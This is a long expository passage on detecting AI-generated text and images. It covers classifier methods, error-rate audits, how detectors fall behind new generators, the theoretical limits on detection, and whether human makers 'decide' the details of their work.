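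Adam and colleagues, who work for or with a competing company, blame the old language models that these methods use for scoring. The models' age may be only part of the cause. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports an AUROC of just 0.702 in English for Binoculars with the newer Qwen2.5 models. The researchers dropped that version and kept the one based on the older Falcon models.

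### Trained text classifiers

Pangram and GPTZero, two widely used commercial detectors, are neural networks trained on labelled texts. The company behind Pangram describes its method in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024). It started with about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier, before ChatGPT existed. For human texts in the training set, language models wrote "synthetic mirrors", texts that closely match the originals in content. The mirror of a café review, for example, might be another review of the same café. This keeps the network from relying on topic to tell human texts from AI texts.

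Most of these pairs are easy, and the network soon stops learning from them. The company therefore runs the half-trained network over its large pool of human documents and collects those the network misclassifies as AI-generated. It adds these false positives to the training set, each with a new mirror, and trains the network again. This procedure, called hard negative mining, focuses training on the mistakes that would lead to false accusations.

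GPTZero classifies a text as human, AI or a mix of the two. Without the mixed category, a score of 50% is ambiguous. It could mean that a model wrote half of the text, or that the result for the whole text is uncertain. GPTZero also scores each sentence separately, and its training combines labels for whole texts with labels for individual sentences.

The trap with file formats also exists for text. Adam and colleagues show a public dataset in which the human scientific papers are all in lower case with spaces around the punctuation, while the AI versions have normal capitals. A network trained on it could score highly by detecting capitals. The company has to find and remove such differences before training.

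### How often text detectors are wrong

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) is the most detailed audit of detectors not written by a detector company. Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020. More than half were excerpts from novels, and the rest were news articles, blog posts, résumés, and product and restaurant reviews. They then had GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each write 1,992 passages that matched the human ones in content and length. They ran all the passages through three commercial detectors and a free one, a RoBERTa network trained on the output of the 2019 model GPT-2.

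They reported errors both at the threshold that worked best for each detector in each genre and at a threshold of 0.5 for all detectors and genres.

| Detector | Human passages flagged, best thresholds | AI passages missed, best thresholds | Human passages flagged at 0.5 | AI passages missed at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0–0.8% | 0–2% | 0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| OriginalityAI | 0–2.2% | 0–4.5% | 0.1% | 2.7–37% |
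| GPTZero | 0–2.4% | 0–7% | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| RoBERTa | 31–78% | 0.5–51% | 95% | 0.5–1.8% |

The ranges cover the six genres, the four generators or both. The results at the best thresholds overstate the detectors' accuracy, because Jabarian and Imas chose those thresholds using the same passages they then tested on. Pangram's best thresholds ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1.0 for novels, which a user could not have guessed. The columns for a threshold of 0.5 are closer to normal use, and they show that a high AUROC can mislead. OriginalityAI's AUROC on Claude Opus 4's passages was at least 0.98 in every genre, but it missed 37% of those passages because they scored below 0.5.

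Short texts were harder to classify. On passages under 50 words, Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of human passages, depending on the genre, and GPTZero missed up to 44% of generated ones. The 44% figure is for news items, of which there were only about nine per model. The economists also ran the generated passages through StealthGPT, a program that rewrites text to evade detectors. GPTZero then missed about half or more of them in most genres, while Pangram still caught nearly all of the longer ones.

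The generators in that audit are now more than a year old, but newer tests of the leading detectors mostly give similar results. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, used 36,427 documents from 24 public collections. Pangram 4.1 caught 97% of the texts written entirely by a model and flagged none of 9,687 human texts in English. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found no errors by either Pangram or GPTZero on 200 human texts and 200 by recent models. The first study's result on human texts is stronger evidence because its sample is larger. If a detector makes no mistakes on n texts, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n, which is 1.5% for 200 texts and 0.03% for 9,687.

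Desai and colleagues also found that a detector no longer needs special training. They gave general-purpose models a single text and a prompt asking who wrote it. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully generated texts, as Pangram did, and wrongly flagged one of the 9,687 human texts. GPT-4o, from 2024, was right only 55% of the time on a smaller sample. The newer models sometimes cited evidence other than style. About a tenth of Claude Opus 5.5's explanations for human texts mentioned that a date in the text was earlier than the first language models. However, when the researchers replaced all the years in 190 documents with 2026, the model's verdicts hardly changed, so it did not depend on the dates.

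Commercial detectors rank differently depending on who tests them. In a paper from GPTZero, Adam and colleagues report that the company's detector caught at least 97% of the generated texts in all five genres, while Pangram 3.1 caught 87% of the abstracts and 89% of the product reviews. One member of Desai and colleagues' team works for the company that makes Pangram. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), which compared seven detectors to choose one for research, ranked Pangram first and GPTZero second. Jabarian and Imas also ranked Pangram first. In most tests, both are far ahead of the free methods.

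Even so, the best figures do not hold for every kind of text. *SnapJudge* (2026) tested Pangram 4 on mathematical proofs copied as text from PDFs, the form in which most people would have them. Pangram labelled only 32% of the AI-written proofs as involving AI. It caught 66% when the threshold was lowered so that it would flag one human proof in a thousand.

A trained classifier can also miss text from a new generator until the company updates it. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) tested Pangram 3.2 shortly after the release of GPT-5.4 and found that it classified 66% of that model's scientific abstracts as fully human. It did not mistake any of the human abstracts in the same test for AI writing. A later version did much better, presumably because the company had added GPT-5.4 text to its training data.

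### Predictable wording can be deliberate

Low perplexity means that a language model could have predicted the wording, but a person may still have chosen it deliberately. The delegates who wrote the US Constitution argued over its clauses for months, yet Binoculars gives it a score of 0.76, well within the machine range. The text has appeared so often in their training data that language models have memorized much of it. Of the 11 famous texts that Hans and colleagues tested, three scored as machine-generated.

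Random strings of tokens, which nobody had any reason to choose, scored about 1.35 on average, while human writing averages about 1. Because a language model would almost never produce such strings, they score as more human than the Constitution.

Ordinary writing has the same problem. A novelist may end a character's furious letter with "Yours sincerely" because the character is too proud to show anger. The phrase is as predictable as any in English, and the whole scene may depend on it. In the other direction, a user can make a generated story less predictable by raising the temperature, but neither the user nor anyone else has decided on the unlikely words that result. (Later measures of how much a detail tells the reader try to separate these cases.)

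The traces in images are even less related to the maker's decisions. A photographer who passes a photograph through an autoencoder keeps the subject, framing and light, but the result comes out of a decoder, which is what a reconstruction test is designed to detect. An illustrator who specifies every object in a generated scene and rejects fifty versions gets an image with the same kind of trace as someone who typed "a man and a dog".

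It is harder to tell what a trained classifier responds to. A human text and its synthetic mirror share a subject but differ in many other ways. One difference may be that the human writer had reasons for more of the details. Pangram might have learned to use that difference, but it could also have reached the same accuracy from word choice and sentence rhythm alone, so its low error rates are not evidence that missing decisions are detectable.

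## Why detectors and generators keep overtaking each other

A detector that works well one month may miss most of the output of a generator released the next. Several kinds of changes to generators can defeat detectors, though developers rarely make them for that purpose.

### Errors that customers dislike

Krea had a commercial reason to train its image model against extra fingers, since few customers want images with that error. The company would have made the same correction even if nobody had tried to detect AI images, but the correction also removed a clue for viewers who had been counting fingers to identify them.

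Traces that readers can't name may disappear in the same way. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, asked trained writers to compare passages by people with passages by language models. These readers tended to reject the AI passages that the detector Pangram scored as most machine-like. The odds that they would choose a passage as the better imitation of an author fell by a factor of 6.3 from the bottom to the top of Pangram's scale. Clichés explained about 16% of the link between Pangram's score and the readers' choices. A company that trained its model to please such readers would also make its text harder to detect. General readers did not mark down the detectable passages, so training on their preferences would be less likely to remove these traces.

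Nobody can see the two-pixel patterns that enlargement leaves in a picture, so customers have no reason to complain about them. The patterns can last until a developer changes the generator's design or trains it against a detector.

### Signs that people can avoid

Once a sign of AI generation is public, writers and developers can avoid it, as the history of the em dash suggests. Some companies also sell "humanizers", programs that rewrite AI text to make it pass as human.

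Removing a known sign of AI generation is easier than evading a detector, because a trained network can combine many weak regularities that appear on no list. The detector's developers can also train it on rewritten texts. According to company figures reported in The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector…* (2026), Pangram 4 recognised the AI contribution in 98.83% of texts from 13 common humanizers. Independent tests might find a lower rate, particularly for humanizers released later.

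### Detector scores as training targets

A developer can also train a generator directly against a detector. GANs, the adversarial image models that preceded diffusion, had a detector built into their training. One network, the generator G, turns random noise z into a picture G(z). Another, the discriminator D, estimates the probability that a picture is real. Training adjusts both networks using the quantity

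V = E[ln D(x)] + E[ln(1 − D(G(z)))]

where x is a real picture and E means the average over many pictures. The discriminator's training raises V, and the generator's training lowers it. Suppose the discriminator gives a generated picture a 10% chance of being real. The second term is then ln 0.9, or −0.11. If the generator improves until the discriminator says 50%, the term falls to ln 0.5, or −0.69. In the ideal end state, generated pictures have exactly the same distribution as real ones, and the discriminator answers 50% every time.

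Real GANs could produce pictures that fooled the discriminator but still contained patterns that showed up in a frequency spectrum. Training a generator against one detector removes what that detector responds to, but a detector that measures something else may still work. The developers of the first detector can also collect the new pictures and retrain it on them.

Developers now use narrower versions of this idea. Krea, for example, trains against its own fault detector, and *GenShield* (2026) combines detecting generated images with correcting their artifacts.

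### Retraining after each release

Detector developers can't train on a generator's output before the generator exists. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) compares the problem to malware detection, where new kinds of malware appear after a detector is already in use. The main risk is that the detector fails to flag many pictures from the new generator while still looking reliable on familiar ones.

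In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) measured this effect for text. They had 23 models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 abstracts that a scientific journal had published before ChatGPT. The models dated from June 2023 to August 2026. They then trained detectors on different selections of models and set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of human abstracts.

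Detectors trained on a model caught a median of 99.9% of that model's rewrites. Detectors trained only on the same company's earlier models caught a median of 95.4% for 18 of the 20 new models, but only 26.6% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer. Those two models also differed most from their predecessors in word frequencies. A detector's age therefore matters less than whether a new model's vocabulary has changed. Detectors can also fail on older models. Those trained on the GPT-5.6 models caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites.

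A journal needs to detect text from both old and new models, because old text stays in circulation. Nakajima and Mizuno ran all 23 detectors and flagged an abstract if any of them did. This caught at least 98.6% of each model's rewrites but also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts, because each extra detector added some false alarms. A single detector trained on all 23 models flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed 34% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

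The rewrites in this experiment kept the scientists' main points, so the detectors were presumably responding to wording rather than to whether anyone had decided what the abstract should say.

Image detectors can also recover after a new generator is released. *Automated In-the-Wild Data Collection for Continual AI Generated Image Detection* (Pantsios, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2026) found that a small amount of data from the new generator is enough for a detector to adapt. The team also collected images through fact-checking articles, and their full method raised the average accuracy of two detectors by 8% and 9%.

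Retraining a detector can make it worse at recognising images from older generators, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. *Generalizable and Adaptive Continual Learning Framework for AI-generated Image Detection* (2026) describes a detector that its developers retrained whenever its accuracy on new pictures fell below 90%. They measured forgetting by taking the change in accuracy on each earlier generator since the detector first learned it, then averaging those changes. If accuracy fell from 98% to 92% on one generator and from 96% to 94% on another, the average would be −4 points.

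### Fine-tuning on authors' books

Chakrabarty and colleagues also tested how much detection depends on a model's training. They asked 28 writers from leading US creative writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, which included 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the author's style and a detailed description of the passage's content. The researchers also fine-tuned a separate version of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

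The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of one human and one AI passage, without knowing which was which. No writer judged a pair that included their own work. The table gives the approximate chance that a reader chose the AI passage. (The figures for prompted models follow from the study's odds ratios.)

| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
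|---|---|---|
| Trained writers: closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers: better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers: closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers: better written | 57% | 70% |

Pangram classified 97% of the prompted passages as AI-generated, but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. GPTZero's rate fell from 91% to zero. The fine-tuned passages shared little wording with the authors' books, so the models were not simply copying them. Fine-tuning also made the passages less clichéd, and Pangram's score no longer correlated much with the trained writers' preferences.

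The 3% is one passage out of 30, so a larger sample could give a somewhat different rate, but chance can't plausibly explain a fall from 97%. A more serious limit is that every fine-tuned passage was short and came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The study also did not test whether a detector could learn to recognise such passages from examples.

Its results provide little evidence about missing decisions, because the instructions described passages by human authors, who had already decided much of what happened in them.

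Models seem to keep more of their own style when they imitate authors without fine-tuning. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) reports that each model's style remained distinct from those of human authors and other models. Imitations of some authors might still pass an authorship test.

### A limit on every detector

If generators keep improving, detectors might eventually have nothing to find. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) proved a limit on detection that depends only on the total variation distance (TV) between generated and human works.

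A rule for selecting works will select some share of the generated works and some share of the human ones. TV is the largest difference between these two shares that any possible rule achieves. If the best rule selects 60% of generated stories and 10% of human ones, TV is 0.5. TV is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

A detector with a threshold is one of these rules, so its detection rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most TV. If TV is 0.5, a detector that flags 1% of human works can catch at most 51% of generated ones.

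The limit on AUROC follows from this. AUROC equals the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. The highest possible curve starts at a detection rate of TV, rises in a straight line until it reaches 1, and stays there. The area under it gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and generated text is 0.5, a detector's AUROC can be at most 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. If the TV is 0.1, the limit is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, little better than guessing. Accusing students would require a much larger distance, because a detector can catch 90% of generated essays while flagging 1% of human ones only if the TV is at least 0.89.

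Because the proof assumes nothing about how the detector works, the bound covers every detector that sees only the work, whether it measures pixels or judges whether anybody had a reason to put the dog on a leash. If generated and human pictures had almost the same distribution, leashes that seem to serve a purpose would be almost equally common in both, and even a very perceptive viewer could not tell the two kinds of picture apart. The proof does not show whether generators will come that close. The bound also does not apply to a teacher who reads a student's drafts as well as the essay, because the drafts are outside evidence.

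Sadasivan and colleagues argue that TV shrinks as models improve, but their evidence is limited. In one experiment, they trained small networks on artificial three-token sequences and found that larger networks came closer to the true distribution. In another, they compared the output of four sizes of GPT-2 with web text. Estimating TV for real text is extremely difficult, so they sorted all tokens into five groups and compared sequences of groups. TV between these sequences fell as the models grew, but the grouping hides differences between tokens in the same group. GPT-2 was also trained only to imitate text, while companies now train their models further on human preferences, which can move their output away from human writing.

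Detection results give a more direct check, because a detector's detection rate minus its false-positive rate can never exceed TV. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Pangram 4.1 had a detection rate of 97% and no false alarms in English, which suggests that TV for that collection was at least about 0.97. A low detection rate doesn't show that TV is small. Pangram's 3% on the fine-tuned passages means only that TV was at least about 0.03, and another detector might still have separated them from human writing.

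### Longer texts and more samples

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the bound looks too pessimistic when a detector can examine more text. Their main example is a social media account, which may contain hundreds of posts. Unless the human and generated distributions are identical, the TV between collections of n independent posts approaches 1 as n grows. The number of posts needed to reach an AUROC of A grows in proportion to

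(1/TV²) · ln(1/(1 − A))

where TV is the distance for a single post.

If 55% of generated posts and 45% of human posts mention the weather, a reader can learn almost nothing about who wrote a post from whether it mentions the weather. But a generator would mention the weather in about 55 of 100 posts and a person in about 45, so counting those posts would give an AUROC of about 0.92. If the rates were 52.5% and 47.5%, the difference would be half as large, and reaching the same AUROC would take about 400 posts.

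The same reasoning applies to longer texts if each sentence adds evidence. Sentences on one topic resemble each other, so each adds less than an independent sample would. Chakraborty and colleagues prove a second version of their result that accounts for this and requires more text. In their experiments with news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs, the AUROC of existing detectors rose from around 0.5 to around 0.9 as the passages grew longer. Automatic paraphrasing lowered performance by about 15%, but longer passages still helped. The generators were GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and early Llama models.

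*Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey of the debate, says that ignoring the length and number of texts leads to a pessimistic conclusion about detection. Considering both helps a platform that can examine many posts from one account more than it helps a teacher with one essay.

More text also helps less when every sample comes from the same person. The calculation above assumes that human posts are independent draws from all human writing, but one person's posts share the same habits. One of the human essayists in Freeburg's study used 17 em dashes per thousand words. With each additional essay by this person, a detector that relied on dashes would assign a higher probability that the writer was a machine.

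### How well detectors have kept up

Trained text detectors have caught up with many new language models, but often only after missing much of their text at first. Emi and Spero reported in 2024 that Pangram's detector worked on models it had not seen in training. But Pangram (2026) announced in spring that the detector had been labelling some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human, and released version 3.3 to correct this.

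Nakajima and Mizuno then tested Pangram 3.3.2 on their rewritten abstracts. It flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts, but the share of rewrites it labelled fully human ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 80% for Muse-Glimmer. Newer models were not consistently harder to detect. Detectors trained only on GPT-5's predecessors had failed to detect its text, yet it was the easiest of the 23 models for Pangram to detect, presumably because the company had trained on GPT-5's output by then.

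The results for mathematical papers are less favourable. *SnapJudge* tested detectors on passages from GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which came out as the study was being finished. Pangram 4 labelled at most a quarter of these passages as AI or mixed. The paper's own detector, which reads images of pages, caught 20% of GPT-6 Astra's proofs, compared with an average of 78% for earlier frontier models. Adding passages from the two new models to its training data, about 1.5% of the total, raised its detection rate for GPT-6 Astra's proofs to 75%. But a version that reads the typesetting code caught 41.5% of Claude Opus 5.5's prose before retraining and only 42% afterwards.

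General-purpose language models may reduce the need for retraining. Desai and colleagues tested 72 of them. GPT-5.2, from 2025, was right about 75% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, about 94%. Detection accuracy was closely correlated with a model's general ability, so the progress that improves generators also improves this kind of detector. On 200 stories that appeared after the models' training data ended, accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction.

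Detectors have a weaker record on images. Ding and colleagues found that most published detectors need retraining to work on images from recent generators. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports better results for a new detector, FOX. Its average AUROC was 0.961 across 33 generators and 0.934 on the 14 released after December 2024. Four other detectors trained on the same data scored between 0.825 and 0.888 on those 14. An AUROC of 0.934 still means that FOX would rate a real picture as more machine-like than a generated one in about one comparison out of 15.

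## What it means for an author to decide a detail

Developers keep retraining detectors because the wording and pixels of generated works change with each new generator. Whether anyone had a reason for a detail is a separate question. Before asking if an audience can answer it, we need to know what counts as a decision and whether people who make things by hand make many of them.

### Reasons, habits and general ideas

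An author decides a detail by choosing one option over others for a reason connected with the work. For example, an illustrator drawing a man and a dog might leave out the leash because the picture is about trust, or include it because the dog will break free on the next page. The reason has to favour the chosen option over the alternatives. Wanting to put something in the man's hand is a reason to draw an object, but it doesn't favour a leash over an umbrella.

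The maker doesn't have to be conscious of the reason. A novelist may delete a word because the sentence feels wrong, and notice only later that the word gave away the ending. We can distinguish an unconscious reason from a habit by asking whether the detail would have been different if the work had a different purpose. If an illustrator puts a leash on every dog, whatever the picture is about, the leash is a habit. An audience usually can't check this, since it sees only the finished version.

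A decision does not require effort, skill or originality. An artist may spend an afternoon shading a wall with two thousand pen strokes to carry out a single decision, while a cartoonist can decide a character's expression in a second. A thriller writer who gives the villain a scar so readers will distrust him has decided on the scar, even though the idea is neither new nor good.

Having a general idea for a work is also different from deciding its details. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang illustrated this in an interview with Erickson (2025), *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention*. He imagined a kiosk where a customer describes the plot of a book, and a hidden librarian finds the closest match in a vast library, changes the names and hands over the text. In Chiang's view, the customer is no more the book's author than someone who has the idea of a flying car is its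 inventor.

### Ten thousand choices and a hundred

In an essay published in The New Yorker in August 2024, Chiang argues that a fiction writer chooses almost every word, consciously or not, so a ten-thousand-word story takes about ten thousand choices. Someone who gives a generator a hundred-word prompt makes about a hundred choices, and the generator has to supply the rest (quoted in Oliver 2024, *Why Ted Chiang was wrong*). According to Programmable Mutter's *Even if AI makes art, it may be bad for culture*, Chiang thinks the generator supplies them either by averaging many people's choices, which leads to the least interesting ones, or by copying a particular style.

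Chiang called the numbers an oversimplification. They count every word as one choice, although picking "a" or "the" settles much less than deciding whether the hero dies. Counting decisions in bits allows for this difference, but his argument needs only a large gap between the two numbers. In the interview, he compared a prompt to the controls of a vehicle. A pilot needs more controls than a driver because a plane can move in more ways than a car. A picture can vary in an enormous number of ways, and a painting program such as Photoshop lets an artist control many of them, while a short prompt controls few.

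Oliver replies that a user can prompt again, and that a model makes very different choices depending on the prompt. Wong (2024) writes in *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art* that Chiang had already accepted that someone who typed tens of thousands of words into an image generator might deserve to be called an artist, but expected such cases to be extremely rare. Repeated prompting has a limit with text, because a user who specified every word of a story would already have written it. Chiang told the Center for Digital Humanities, in *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (2025), that a writer's medium is sentences, and that he couldn't picture a technology offering more control over them.

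The US Copyright Office has considered who, if anyone, is the author of a generated picture. The National Law Review quotes its conclusion that a user who keeps revising a prompt is "re-rolling" the dice, which produces more pictures to choose from but no more control over them. The artist Jason Allen argues instead, in a lawsuit described in The Illusion of More's *USCO Issues 2nd Report on Artificial Intelligence*, that his prompts were deliberate steps towards an image he had in mind. Each description fits some prompts. A user who submits "a man and a dog" forty times has not yet decided whether the dog has a leash, but does decide by changing the prompt to "a man and a dog with no leash".

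Another reply is that selecting is a form of deciding. *What Ted Chiang's New Yorker Essay Gets Wrong About Art and AI* gives the example of Marcel Duchamp, who turned ordinary objects into art just by choosing them. Jones Day's *Copyrightability of AI Outputs* (2025) reports the U.S. Copyright Office's stricter position that selecting a single generated output is not itself a creative act. But the Office was addressing copyright ownership, which requires a human author to have determined "sufficient expressive elements", according to its announcement, *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025). A user's choice can fall short of that standard and still be a decision.

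A third reply is that convention settles much of what people write. Erik Hoel's *Sorry Ted Chiang, humans aren't very original either*, in The Intrinsic Perspective, calls some human choices obvious extrapolations, "almost like an autocomplete". His example is the opening of Chiang's essay, which describes a Roald Dahl story about a writing machine that many other writers on AI had already used. The linguists Erman and Warren (2000) found that ready-made combinations of words make up about half of spoken and written texts on average.

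If half of a ten-thousand-word story consists of ready-made four-word phrases, each chosen as a unit, the writer makes 6,250 choices instead of 10,000. Grammar and habit would reduce the number further, but even 1,000 would be ten times as many as in the prompt, which contains ready-made phrases too. Convention therefore doesn't close the gap Chiang describes between the number of choices in a story and in a prompt. It is a stronger objection to the idea that somebody had a reason for every word.

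A writer can also make decisions with ready-made material. Programmable Mutter describes a character in a Gene Wolfe novel whose government allows its people to speak only in approved sentences. He composed none of these sentences, but he tells a story by deciding the order of twenty-seven of them.

Wong objects more broadly that art doesn't need many decisions at all. Monet's paintings took fewer brushstrokes than the academic paintings of his time, and critics ridiculed them for it. This matters for what deserves to be called art, but a detector only has to establish how a work was made. Chiang's argument doesn't help much with that either. In the interview, he imagined an app that produces an emotionally moving picture at every touch of a button, and was willing to suppose that no measurable property would distinguish these pictures from the paintings in a museum. He said a painting's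 value depends partly on the viewer knowing how it was made. A person could therefore accept that the story took ten thousand choices and still doubt that a reader could find them.

### Details that don't fit the idea

Tomas Pueyo, who writes the newsletter Uncharted Territories, claims that viewers can see whether an author decided a detail. In 2026 he ran a poster competition and received many AI-generated entries. One illustrated the phrase "burn the ships", from the story that Hernán Cortés destroyed his fleet in Mexico so that his men could only go forward. The poster had parchment edges, the newsletter's colours, and lines in the water like those on a map. It also showed a man walking towards the burning ships. Pueyo argues that anyone with enough insight to make this poster would have shown the man leaving them. He also asks why the man wears what looks like English clothing from the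 1800s, and how the ship got so far inland.

According to Pueyo, looking at art largely means working out what its maker was thinking. When detail took time to add, an intricate picture was a sign that somebody had thought about it. A generator can add detail without any thought about its purpose, so a viewer who looks closer finds nothing to work out. Pueyo calls this visual density without density of intention.

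The man's direction is a better clue than most because it contradicts the poster's idea, whereas a leash that nobody decided on does not. Even the direction could have a reason, since an illustrator might want to show how hard it is to leave. Pueyo's competition also included exceptions among both the human and the AI entries. He couldn't work out why one human entrant had drawn a deer, or what its colours meant. The winner, who used AI, submitted seven concepts, and Pueyo found that everything in the first five was there for a reason. Those designs were simple, so they had fewer details that could lack a reason. Pueyo was also only one judge, and he often knew or assumed that a poster was AI-generated before he looked for gaps in its logic.

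In prose, the problem is more evenly spread, according to the writer and editor Eve Fairbanks. In The Atlantic's *The Biggest Tell That Something Was Written By AI* (2026), she describes AI text as almost impossible to edit because "every element is equally off". She lists a bland tone, baffling word choices, a structure that makes little sense, missing parts of the argument and false facts. She attributes this to the lack of a train of thought behind the text. That would explain the evenness, because a person who cares about the argument may neglect the commas, so their faults collect where they weren't paying attention. Fairbanks gives no counts, and she could only describe the AI texts she had recognised.

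ChatGPT had described market delusions as "wearing a little tech-futurist hat", and she also asked it why the hat was little. It answered that this made the delusion look like a raccoon that had found a conference badge. When she asked why a raccoon, it wrote about alleys and storm drains. When she suggested that the metaphor made no sense, it agreed. These answers are poor evidence that the model had a reason for the hat, but they don't show that it had none. People also invent reasons for choices they made without thinking, and a model trained to be agreeable might abandon a good reason as readily as a bad one.

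Fairbanks's best example of a decision comes from a reconciliatory email she wrote to a boyfriend ten years ago and never sent, because she couldn't get the phrasing right. Much later she realised that she hadn't meant what she was trying to write. Struggling with the details had changed the general idea. Pueyo sees the same connection in pictures. He thinks an idea for a picture works only if somebody carries it out with care.

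### The argument in four premises

Chiang, Pueyo and Fairbanks each support part of a longer argument:

1. People who make things by hand must settle each detail.
2. Settled details fit a purpose.
3. Generators fill in details without a purpose.
4. An audience can see the difference.

If all four premises hold, an audience can recognise generated work by details that serve no purpose. The artist Ilzo tried to do this with a painted gate.

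The word "settle" makes it easy to miss a gap between the first two premises. A painter has to settle what a man's shoes look like, because some paint has to go where the feet are, but may do so out of habit, by copying a photograph or by accident. The shoes are sure to fit a purpose only if the painter decided on them.

People need not decide every detail for the argument to work, but purposeful details must be more common in human works than in generated ones, by a margin an audience can notice. That may be true of careful illustrations and short stories, but several other kinds of human work contain many undecided details.

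### Human works that nobody decided in full

Photographers don't decide most of the details in their photographs. A street photographer chooses the place, the moment and the framing, but the camera also records a passer-by's shoelaces. Chiang accepts that photographers make enough choices to be artists, but a detector that looked for undecided details would still flag nearly every holiday snapshot. Recorded details do, however, have causes in a shared scene. The same rain can wet the shoelaces and leave a puddle, so the two details may fit together even though neither serves a purpose.

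Some artists deliberately give up control over details. Wong mentions a famous collage whose maker dropped strips of paper and pasted them where they landed, and Salvador Dalí, who fired ink-filled bullets at lithographic stones. The artist chooses a procedure that then determines the details, which sounds much like prompting. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, the Copyright Office rejected a comparison between prompting and Jackson Pollock's paintings, reasoning that Pollock controlled the colours, the number of layers and the movements of his body, even though he couldn't control where each drop landed.

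Philip K. Dick threw coins to consult the I Ching, an ancient Chinese book of divination, and determine what happened in *The Man in the High Castle*. Chiang similarly considers this legitimate because the coins only prompted Dick to write, and he still had to produce the sentences. A reader who knows nothing of the coins can't tell which events came from them.

Abstract paintings can test whether people see intention in a picture without knowing its purpose. In *Traces of Intentionality*, Straffon, Perea‐García and colleagues (2025) compared ten abstract paintings by untrained adults with ten by chimpanzees. The adults had two minutes per picture and were told not to depict anything. The researchers paired paintings with similar brightness, number of colours and visual variety. Their 68 participants identified the kind of painter correctly 69% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A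 second group rated the paintings from 0 to 100. The human paintings scored about 9 points higher for intention to create art, 12 points higher for balance and 14 for organisation, but no higher for complexity.

The chimpanzees had used oil paint and the people water-based paint, so the researchers also showed versions with matching colours and slightly blurred textures. These changes made it harder for participants to tell whether a chimpanzee or a person had made a painting. They also raised the intention ratings, by an estimated 14 points for the chimpanzees' paintings and 8 for the human ones. The estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that a cleaner surface can add more to how deliberate a painting looks than having a human painter does. Image generators are very good at producing clean surfaces. Unlike chimpanzees, they have also learned from millions of human pictures, so we can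 infer little from the 69% about how well people would recognise generated images.

In ornament, one decision can cover thousands of details. A carver may choose a leaf for the first panel of a frieze and repeat it along the whole wall. Wong discusses the Jacquard loom, which weaves complex textiles from instructions on punched cards. The designer chooses the pattern, and the loom places the threads. In both cases, no one has a separate reason for each repetition. A viewer who looked for one would wrongly conclude that the maker had paid no attention.

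Hack work is harder to reconcile with the second premise. A writer paid by the word may describe a hotel lobby at length, including a chandelier only because it adds to the fee, as a fountain would have. The result can resemble generated text because the details in both add length without saying more about the subject. Readers could correctly notice that nobody cared about the lobby and still wrongly conclude that the description was generated.

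Someone who chooses an image from hundreds of samples can decide some of its details, even though a generator made them all. Suppose a user generates 300 pictures of a man and a dog, and keeps one because the man is looking away from the dog. The user has decided on the direction of his gaze. If the dog is also on a leash, the user has decided on that only if they preferred it to versions without one. When the Copyright Office tested a prompt for a picture of a cat, the image included details that the prompt had not specified, including the cat's expression, the clothes beneath its robe and an incongruous human hand. Someone might keep that picture for the expression without noticing the hand, and then they would not have decided on the hand.

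### Fingernails and a barometer

The art historian Giovanni Morelli looked for undecided details to identify human painters. In the 1870s he began publishing a method for attributing paintings by comparing ears, fingernails and similar features. He reasoned that copyists would imitate a master's faces and poses but draw the ears in their own way, and that the master also drew ears by habit. His most famous success was attributing to Giorgione a *Sleeping Venus* in Dresden that the gallery had catalogued as a copy after Titian.

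If Morelli was right, the details a painter thinks about least can reveal the most about who the painter was. They resemble the overuse of the name Elias in generated stories, because both patterns come from the maker and have little to do with the particular work. An ear that serves no purpose in a picture therefore doesn't show that a machine made it. To tell a painter's habit from a generator's default, a detector would need data on how each usually depicts ears, and it would then be using a statistical trace.

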